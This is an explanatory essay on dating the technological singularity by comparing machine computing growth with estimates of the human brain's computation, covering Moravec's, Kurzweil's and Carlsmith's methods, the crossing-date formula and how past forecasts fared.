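# Dating the Singularity by When Machine Computation Equals Human Computation

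## The forecast and the terms it uses

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence changes human affairs so much that earlier trends no longer guide prediction. Since the 1970s a few writers have tried to put a year on it, or on the human-level machines they expect to bring it about, by comparing how much computing a human brain does with how much machines can do. The best known of them are the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their forecast has four steps:

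1. Estimate how much computing a human brain, or all human brains together, can do.
2. Measure how fast machine computing capacity has grown, and extend that growth into the future.
3. Find the date at which the machine figure reaches the human figure. This is the crossing date.
4. Infer that human affairs will change radically at that date or soon after it.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, stated the first three in a single sentence: take an estimate of the brain's capacity, extrapolate processor speed, and calculate when computers will have enough raw power to match a human intellect. Moravec had gone through all four twenty years earlier, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He used two methods to derive a millionfold gap between the computers of the day and intelligent nervous systems, argued that electronics could close it in ten years,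 and concluded that intelligent machines might replace evolution by mutation and natural selection with a much faster process.

The first three steps use arithmetic to estimate the year when hardware will match human computation. The last step is a claim about history, which needs support beyond that arithmetic.

### Where the word comes from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word "singularity" into use in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) did not use the word, but it described the mechanism that most later writers associate with it. A machine that far surpassed people at every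 intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* traces the modern sense to his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, where he compared that arrival to the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

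None of the three defined the singularity by a computation count. Von Neumann, as Ulam reported, was talking about the pace of technology in general. Good's criterion was intellectual performance, and he doubted that a machine would have to equal the brain's activity to reach it. He cited neuron numbers and pulse rates to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need a great many parts working at once. But he also argued that because neurons are unreliable, much of the brain's activity must be redundant, so its operations per second might far exceed what a computer with reliable components would need. Vinge defined the singularity by superhuman intelligence and used hardware only to pick a date. Hardware progress had been so steady that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

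Later surveys of the term support this. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings, from accelerating change to a prediction horizon, and none is a count of computations. The closest model in his survey is "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence, rather than computation, rises at a steady rate past a constant level of human intelligence. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in all the careful accounts. Computations per second per dollar appear there as one of several measures of the acceleration, alongside economic growth and the density of energy flows.

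The mathematical sense of "singularity" can also mislead. Kurzweil, in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrated it with the function 1/x, which grows past every finite limit as x approaches zero. He added that his own curves stay finite and only look vertical to people living through them. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, made the same point as an objection, noting that an exponential function such as 2^t has a finite slope everywhere and so contains no singularity. An exponential curve of machine capacity looks the same just before the crossing as just after it. The crossing date exists because a forecaster set a threshold at the human level, and any special importance it has must come from that threshold.

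### The quantities

"Human computing capacity" here means the power of the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate human behaviour, rather than the speed at which people do sums. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, rated animals and machines by the same measure and put a human being at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He put the human ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of one MIPS. Machines overtook people at arithmetic before the Second World War, when mechanical and electromechanical calculators were already about a thousand times faster than hand calculation.

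The usual unit today is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that may have a fractional part. Older texts use MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or cps (calculations per second). Writers tend to convert between units one for one, as Bostrom did when he gave Moravec's 100 million MIPS as 10^14 operations per second. This is inexact because one processor instruction can do more or less work than one floating-point operation. For AI chips, analysts often count in H100-equivalents, which express a mixed collection of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, each doing roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. A brain-equivalence metric expresses machine capacity as a number of human brains. This requires dividing by an estimate of the brain's capacity, so any error in that estimate carries over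 to the result.

Doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity becomes twice as large. A doubling time means little until one knows what is doubling, and forecasters have used several quantities:

- Price-performance is computing speed per unit of money, often per $1,000. Moravec plotted it for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Bostrom proposed giving the name "Moore's law" to its growth, although Gordon Moore's original observation of 1965 concerned how densely manufacturers could pack circuits on a chip.
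- The stock is all the computing capacity in existence at a given time.
- The flow is the capacity that manufacturers produce in a year.

These can move apart. If buyers double their spending while prices stand still, the flow doubles and price-performance does not change.

"Human computation" can also mean the capacity of one brain or of all living human brains, and popular accounts often conflate the two. Single-brain parity occurs when one machine, or as much hardware as a fixed sum of money buys, matches the estimated capacity of one brain. Aggregate parity occurs when all machines combined match all living human brains combined.

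The date when a computer matches a single human brain depends on how much the computer is allowed to cost. In 1998, Moravec thought the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of a human mind and would pass it in a decade, but he did not expect anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, which he took to mean a "brain" for about $1,000, and he expected that in the 2020s. He therefore based the $1,000 threshold on wages and prices rather than on any property of the brain.

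### The crossing-date formula

Let M0 be machine capacity at a starting date t0, D the doubling time, and H human capacity. After t − t0 years the machines have doubled (t − t0)/D times, so their capacity is M0 × 2^((t − t0)/D). Setting this equal to H and solving for the date gives

**t\* = t0 + D × log2(H/M0)**

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings that separate the machines from the human figure. Multiplying by D converts this number to years.

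A hypothetical world has a million people and a thousand computers. In year 0, each computer has a capacity of 1 unit and each brain 1,000 units. The capacity of the best computer doubles every two years, and so does the total capacity of all computers.

| Comparison | H | M0 | Doublings needed | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine against one brain | 1,000 | 1 | about 10 | year 20 |
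| All machines against all brains | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | about 20 | year 40 |
| One machine against all brains | 1,000,000,000 | 1 | about 30 | year 60 |

Every row assumes the same brains and the same trend, yet the dates span forty years. Using the flow instead of the stock also changes the dates. If nobody scraps a computer, each year's production in this world is about 29 per cent of the stock at the end of that year, so the flow reaches the level of all human brains about three and a half years after the stock does.

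Kurzweil's forecasts show how easily the rows of the table get mixed up. According to the dates that the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way, in *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), copied from his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), $1,000 buys the capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049. The 2049 date belongs to the bottom row, where a single cheap computer matches everyone. It can be mistaken for the date when machines catch up with humanity, but the world's machines combined would have passed humanity long before then. His best-known date, 2045, marks another threshold, a billionfold multiplication of human intelligence, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) distinguishes it from his 2029 date for human-level AI.

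The forecast date is much less sensitive to H than to D. Suppose each brain in the imaginary world had 10,000 units instead of 1,000. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the first crossing would move from year 20 to about year 27. If each brain still had 1,000 units but the doubling time were three years instead of two, the crossing would move to year 30. Bostrom relied on this when he remarked that raising his upper estimate of the brain tenfold would add only three to five years to the date, at doubling times of 12 to 18 months.

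The formula also treats D as constant, which the forecasters did not always believe. Moravec reported a doubling time of two years after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. The crossing comes sooner than the formula gives if doubling times keep shrinking, and later if they lengthen.

### Why forecasters wanted a computation count

The method is attractive because it does not require predicting when theoretical breakthroughs will arrive, which nobody can do by extrapolation. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled working on computer vision in the early 1970s and finding his laboratory's mainframe hopelessly slow even for that one function. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it needed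 two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec set about quantifying the computing power needed instead.

Intelligence is hard to plot on a graph. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills, and no instrument measures that. Walsh pointed out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale one chooses, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, granted that the argument for an intelligence explosion assumes there is a property called intelligence that can be compared between systems. A forecaster who counts operations per second can set these problems aside and compare two numbers, one for machines and one for the human brain.

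The substitution is only worth making if computing power governs what machines can do. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* opens with Moravec's claim that the growth of computing power determines how fast intelligent machines develop. His evidence came largely from robot vision. A computer could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow complex grey patches with 10 MIPS, and follow a road with 100 MIPS. This regularity is real, but it mostly concerns perception. By his own account, the data also ran out around 10,000 MIPS, a factor of ten thousand below his figure for a human being.

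Engineers can test a computer's speed, but the brain figure is less certain because it is inferred from anatomy and from programs that do something similar. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec, who expected hardware parity in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, and that computers might be as many as ten orders of magnitude short.

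### Where the objections fall

Doubts about what neurons do can raise or lower the estimate of the brain's computation. Good's point about redundancy, for example, implies that a machine might need less computation than the brain performs. Other critics question the trend in machine computation. Bostrom used Moore's law but thought it had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and he expected longer-range forecasts to rest on studies of what is physically feasible.

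The threshold may not be objective, because someone has to decide whether to compare one brain or all of them, and a supercomputer or $1,000 worth of hardware. The table above shows how much the forecast depends on these choices. Walsh added that human intelligence is one region on a wide spectrum and that nothing obvious makes it a tipping point.

Critics who raise the software objection accept the crossing date but deny that capable machines will arrive with it. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, so extrapolating from hardware was a poor guide. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of an intelligence explosion, also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem. The forecasters had already conceded much of this. Vinge expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful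 than the brain, and Kurzweil gave separate dates for hardware and software, calling computer capacity an enabling factor but not the sole determinant of intelligence.

Some objections to the forecast appeal to emotion, experience and bodily knowledge. If these are further computation that the estimate left out, H is too low, and each factor of ten added to H delays the forecast date by 3.3 doubling times. If they are not computation at all, correcting H won't answer the objections, which then apply to the final inference.

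That inference could also fail if machines equal to people change less than expected. Good thought it fairly probable that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, doubling the expense would make it ultraintelligent. If prices keep falling at a steady rate, the intelligence explosion would then come one doubling time after parity. Walsh's counterexample is a machine that keeps improving itself, with each improvement half as large as the one before. If the first improvement adds half of the machine's original intelligence, the machine keeps getting better but never exceeds twice its original intelligence.

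## How the computing capacity of human brains is estimated

Forecasters use several methods to estimate the human computing capacity in the crossing-date formula. Some choose a part of the brain whose work software can already do, measure how much computation the software uses, and scale that up to the whole brain. Others count neurons and the signals between them, then assign a number of operations to each signal. A few base their estimates on the brain's energy supply or the amount of communication across its internal connections. The estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^21 operations per second, and are far higher for simulations in molecular detail.

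Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined all of these approaches for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might match people. He consulted more than thirty experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that his way of finding experts probably favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

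### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS comes from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres lead from it to the brain, and Moravec took each of them to signal an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. This gives

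**10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS**

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 10^9 instructions per second by this ratio gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He meant the estimate for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

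Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. That is about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, though *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) adds that hardly anyone else could. The check is weak because nobody has measured that fraction. If the brain's capacity were 10^16 instructions per second, Kasparov would have matched Deep Blue using about 1/3,000 of it, and nothing known about chess players rules that out.

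Moravec's other check used memory. A brain with 10^14 synapses (the junctions between neurons), at one byte each, would hold 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate, the usual ratio in computers. But the byte per synapse was a guess. Moravec himself attributed the ratio to customers' preference for machines that can run through their memory in about a second, so the match is weak evidence of how fast a brain computes.

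The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. Carlsmith listed several other functions, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and adapting to changes in light. He then looked at newer models, which use artificial neural networks to predict the spikes, or electrical pulses, that leave the retina in response to natural images. A network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) needs roughly 10^7 FLOP/s per nerve fibre, and one by Batty and colleagues (2017) roughly 10^8, whereas Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second per fibre. The newer figures are uncertain too. The 10^7 estimate is based on 2,500 cells sharing one network, and with the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the computation per cell would be a hundred times higher or more.

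The next uncertainty is how to get from the retina to the brain. Carlsmith tried several ratios:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's retina figure | Whole brain, from the newer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |
| Volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
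| Number of synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by size rather than neuron count, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. In a published exchange with him, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the rest of the brain differ in structure. Sandberg preferred to scale by neuron count, which cuts Moravec's total by a factor of ten or more. But scaling up from the retina may give too low a figure, because the retina learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer connections and less feedback. Moravec replied that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much for survival.

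Carlsmith treated the higher figures as only weak evidence. The newer networks may be much larger than the job requires. An image classifier that handles ten full-colour pictures a second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, while the 2019 network used twice that for a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. The newer models also reproduce the retina's output spike by spike, whereas Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges.

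### Scaling up from other software

The same approach works, roughly, for any skill that machines have acquired. Carlsmith tried it with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier about as accurate as humans on a standard test with 1,000 categories. The classifier needs about 10^9 FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes the 10^10 FLOP/s given above. To estimate the capacity of the whole brain, he had to guess how much of it does this work and how much more computation fully human recognition would take. In his middle case, classification uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain, and a fully human-level system needs a hundred times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His other guesses gave estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

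He doubted that the share of the brain was a meaningful quantity, and compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does many things besides naming objects. In mice, for example, its activity reflects how the animal is moving. Still, he thought the exercise gave some reason to believe that totals around 10^17 are not far too low.

Kurzweil twice estimated the capacity of the whole brain by scaling up from software that does the work of one part. The engineer Lloyd Watts had written software that locates sounds using about 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil estimated that the corresponding region is 0.1 per cent of the brain, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole. A simulation at the University of Texas reproduced 10^4 neurons of the cerebellum with 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, a brain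 of 10^11 neurons needs 10^15 calculations per second.

### Counting neurons and synapses

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive at them and by the number of operations each arrival is worth. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, did the sum as follows:

**10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 calculations per second**

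This is his estimate of the computation needed to simulate the important nonlinear effects in every neuron and every connection. He based his dates instead on 10^16, his estimate for "functional simulation", which reproduces what each brain region does without copying its cells. That is ten times the higher of his two software-based figures. The product above also comes to 10^16 if each transaction takes one calculation instead of a thousand.

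Carlsmith collected many earlier counts, including those of Ralph Merkle (1989), Robert Freitas (1996), Bostrom (1998) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). Set side by side with Kurzweil's count and with Carlsmith's own low and high cases for synapses, they show where the differences arise:

| Count | Synapses | Arrivals per synapse per second | Value of each arrival | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
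| Freitas | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit, with 64 bits to an operation | about 10^12 |
| Carlsmith, low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 operation | 10^13 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 1 operation | 10^15 |
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | about 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^15 | 1 | 100 operations | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 100 | 1,000 operations | 10^19 |

Agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a method and would all be wrong if it were wrong. They also measure different quantities, since some count bits and others count operations.

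The arrival rate is the easiest input to correct. Spikes use energy, and Lennie (2003) used this to estimate that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average 0.16 spikes per second. He calculated that at 1.8 per second, the spikes would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 per second, more than the whole body does. Carlsmith therefore used 0.1 to 1 per second and considered 100 much too high. Putting his rates into Kurzweil's product lowers the total from 10^19 to between 10^16 and 10^17.

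Carlsmith's own estimate adds up several kinds of work:

- **Synapses.** Between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. The simplest model spends one FLOP on each, to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allowed up to 100, enough to cover an estimate of 40 FLOPs for the way the effect rises and fades.
- **Deciding when to fire.** A unit like those in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, costs about 100 FLOP/s. A more lifelike model by Eugene Izhikevich costs about 10^4, and the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the ion currents through the cell membrane, about 10^6. For 10^11 neurons these make 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s.
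- **Learning.** Carlsmith allowed from less than one to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike. The usual training methods in AI roughly double the cost of running a network.
- **Everything else.** Other cells and slower chemical signals also affect what neurons do, but he judged that they would add little to the total. One reason was energy: by one estimate, a non-neuronal brain cell uses about 3 per cent as much as a neuron.

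The rounded total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. It depends heavily on counting a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives. If a simulation had to update every synapse every millisecond, at one FLOP per update, the synapses alone would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

No one has yet confirmed such a model by building a brain or even a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Biologists did not know enough about what the neurons do, and this seemed to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

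Counting parts can also give far too high a figure, as Carlsmith showed with a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. A count of the brain's parts would also give too high a figure if much of the brain's activity is redundant, as Good suspected. The activity of thousands of neurons in a local network, for instance, seems to vary in only about ten independent ways. An analyst who counts the wrong parts could also miss something essential and get too low a figure, but Carlsmith found the arguments for smaller figures stronger.

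### The complexity of a single neuron

All of these counts assume that a neuron is a fairly simple device. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tested how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one. They gave random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and trained networks to predict the cell's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulated cell, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

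Working from the 2020 preprint, Carlsmith calculated that the large network performs about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of the cell's activity. That is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, which is two million times his best guess for the brain.

There are good reasons not to adopt that total. The experiment shows that a network of this size is enough, but the researchers expected that someone might find a much smaller one. They also required more precision than the brain may need, since in many circuits the average firing rate may matter more than the timing of each spike. Finally, multiplying by 10^11 assumes that every neuron is as complicated as the one they simulated. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those have comparatively few synapses. Counting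 only the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex still gives about 3 × 10^20, which is far above 10^15.

The size of the network may not show what the cell itself can do. Carlsmith pointed out that a hurricane cannot do what a supercomputer can, even though predicting the hurricane may take a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the cell's abilities directly by teaching a real neuron of this type to do something that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agreed that success would be very strong evidence that simple models underestimate neurons.

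Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, offered an argument for the lower estimate. Much of a neuron's complexity lies in its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, which can transform signals before they reach the cell body. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs and one nonlinear step at the end takes perhaps 10, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs arrive on ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, the total rises only to 1,120. A neuron cannot have more such branches than inputs, so they can increase the total at most about elevenfold.

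Carlsmith noted a gap in this argument. It compares the dendritic branches with a model that already processes every input at every moment, whereas his own estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second. If the branches need updating every millisecond, a few hundred of them per neuron could multiply his total by a hundred or more. He considered dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires.

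Experts who know the same experiments still disagree about how much biological detail matters, partly because they start from different assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and want proof that more detail matters, while others start with the full biology and want proof that any of it can safely be left out. Neither side can get that proof, because current instruments cannot record all of a neuron's inputs at once in a living brain.

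### Limits from energy and communication

One can estimate an upper limit on the brain's computing capacity from its power use, without knowing how neurons work. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, which would limit a computer with the brain's energy supply to about 9 × 10^20 such operations per second. Today's multiplication circuits erase about 512 bits per operation, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 operations per second.

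This limit applies to computers that work like ours, and the brain may work differently. A computation can in principle avoid erasing bits by keeping its inputs, and the brain might do something that erases few bits but takes many FLOPs to imitate. Most of the experts who discussed the point with Carlsmith nevertheless expected the true requirement to be well below the limit. He followed their view and put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at below 10 per cent.

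A different energy argument estimates the brain's computing capacity from the energy computers use. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, examined a claim by the physicist Lawrence Krauss that implied a computer like the brain would draw 10 terawatts. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, that power would support 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than nearly all other estimates of the brain. Sandberg compared this figure with graphics processors of the time, which transcribed speech tolerably well. If the brain needed 4 × 10^20 operations per second, transcribing speech would amount to about a hundred-billionth of the brain's computation, and he thought the share was clearly larger.

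The research group AI Impacts suggested measuring communication instead, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which count how often a system passes a message along one of its connections. The group estimated the brain's communication at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. In a small set of computers, it found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio of communication to calculation, its capacity is roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But there is no reason to expect evolution to have produced the same ratio that computer makers chose. Carlsmith reported this estimate without vetting it.

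### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions. In a 2008 study of how one might copy a brain in software, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail. A model of whole populations of neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s, a network of individual spiking neurons 10^18, a model that also tracks the chemistry of metabolism 10^25, and a model of single molecules 10^43. Participants in a workshop on the subject mostly thought that a working copy would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolic model.

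Moravec's standard required a machine only to imitate what people do, so the machine could skip any detail that doesn't affect the result. But studying brains cannot reveal the smallest computer that would meet this standard. Carlsmith compared the problem to planning a brick bridge by looking at an existing bridge. If the existing bridge is brick, the number of bricks in it is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. If it is steel, it has no single equivalent in bricks.

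Confusing these questions can change an estimate greatly. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) summarised Carlsmith's four methods as converging on a range of 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s. But Carlsmith's preferred range was 10^13 to 10^17, and he wrote that the requirement probably does not exceed 10^21. Treating that probable upper bound as part of the estimate puts the middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, at 10^18, which is a thousand times his best guess.

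*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the human brain at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and at 6.24 × 10^18 by a second calculation based on storage. The first range comes from multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations each and a firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 per second. That is the fastest a neuron can fire, so the estimate assumes that every neuron fires at its limit all the time. With Carlsmith's average firing rates, the same formula gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

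Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, used 10^16 FLOP/s as a central value for the brain's computing capacity, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and wrote that the question "has no canonical answer". He said that counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and that including activity inside the dendrites raises the figure. He offered the number as a rough yardstick for large amounts of computing and did not claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

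A computer needs memory and fast connections as well as speed. When Izhikevich simulated a brain, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory required to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to rebuild the brain's wiring at every time step. Carlsmith's figures all assume enough memory, and connections fast enough to keep the processors busy. A machine that reaches 10^15 FLOP/s without these could not do the brain's work, even with perfect software.

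### From one brain to all of humanity

To get a figure for the human race, Kurzweil multiplied his estimate for one brain by a round ten billion people:

**10^10 brains × 10^16 calculations per second = 10^26 calculations per second**

With the population of 8.1 billion that Sharma used, the total is 8 × 10^25. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about a single brain. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, humanity's total is 8 × 10^22, and at 10^17 it is 8 × 10^26. This uncertainty does not average out over billions of people, because the same estimate is used for each of them.

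Multiplying one brain's capacity by the number of people also assumes that the capacities of separate brains can be added together. Differences between people hardly matter, since healthy adult brains vary in size by at most a factor of about two. Treating the total as a single quantity of computing is more doubtful, because people have to speak, write or gesture to share what they know, and the neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that various kinds of human movement convey only about 10 to 40 bits per second. So 10^26 describes ten billion separate computers with very slow links between them, whatever a society may achieve by dividing up its work. Each brain also uses part of its capacity to see, balance and move one body.

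Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, faced a similar problem in predicting how many AI systems with mind-like traits there will be. Counting basic operations would have spared him from deciding where one system ends and the next begins, but he would then have had to interpret the totals. He mainly counted individuals instead. A machine that performs 10^26 operations per second could in principle apply them all to one problem, which ten billion people cannot do with their brains.

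## How machine capacity was extrapolated to a date, and how the dates fared

Moravec revised his forecast three times between 1974 and the late 1990s. Over those years, his estimate of the brain's computing capacity rose a hundredfold, and he lowered the assumed price of the machine from billions of dollars to $1,000. The lower price delayed the date much more than the higher brain estimate did. Kurzweil took his dates from a curve fitted to a century of computing machines. The price of computing has since fallen much more slowly than he projected. Total AI computing has still grown fast, mainly because companies now spend far more on it.

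### Moravec's four forecasts

Moravec made his first estimate in the early 1970s by comparing the number of switching operations in a brain with the number in computer circuits. He arrived at about 10^12 operations per second, when the computers AI researchers used ran at about 10^6. A transistor had cost $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, and Intel had begun to put a whole computer on a chip. A million of those chips wired together might reach 10^12. In 1974 he estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars, with researchers developing the programs on it as it grew.

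By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would pay for an Apollo programme in AI. Moravec now thought that an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could build a supercomputer with the necessary power in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even an AI supercomputer looked unlikely, so he asked when an ordinary research budget would be enough. He switched to the retina method, scaled up by neuron count, and got 10^13 operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, which raised the brain figure to 10^14, and he lowered the price to $1,000. These changes gave a date of about 2030.

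| Forecast made | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Date | Speed needed per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Apollo-scale project, a few billion dollars | about 1984 | about 3 × 10^5, at $3 billion |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | One supercomputer | about 2000 | no price given |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 | 10^12 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | about 2030 | 10^14 |

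Moravec's date moved from 1984 to the 2020s mostly because he changed his mind about what people would pay. He had learned little about brains or chips that would explain so long a delay. Transistors were getting a hundred times cheaper every decade, so what a dollar could buy doubled every 18 months. At that rate, the tenfold increase in the brain figure adds five years, and lowering the price from $3 billion to $10,000 adds another 27. Together they move the date from 1984 to about 2016, close to the early end of his new range.

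The predicted date hardly moved between the 1980s and the 1990s, although the computation required per dollar rose a hundredfold. At an 18-month doubling time, that increase should have delayed the date by ten years, but new data showed prices falling faster than before, which roughly cancelled the delay. Because two large changes happened to offset each other, the steady date is weak evidence that the method was converging on an answer.

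Moravec's supercomputer forecast predicted the hardware well. By the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded 10^13 operations per second, ten times the brain figure he had started with. In 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. None of these machines was available for robotics. The company Seegrid was then building self-navigating vehicles that ran on about 10^9 operations per second, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

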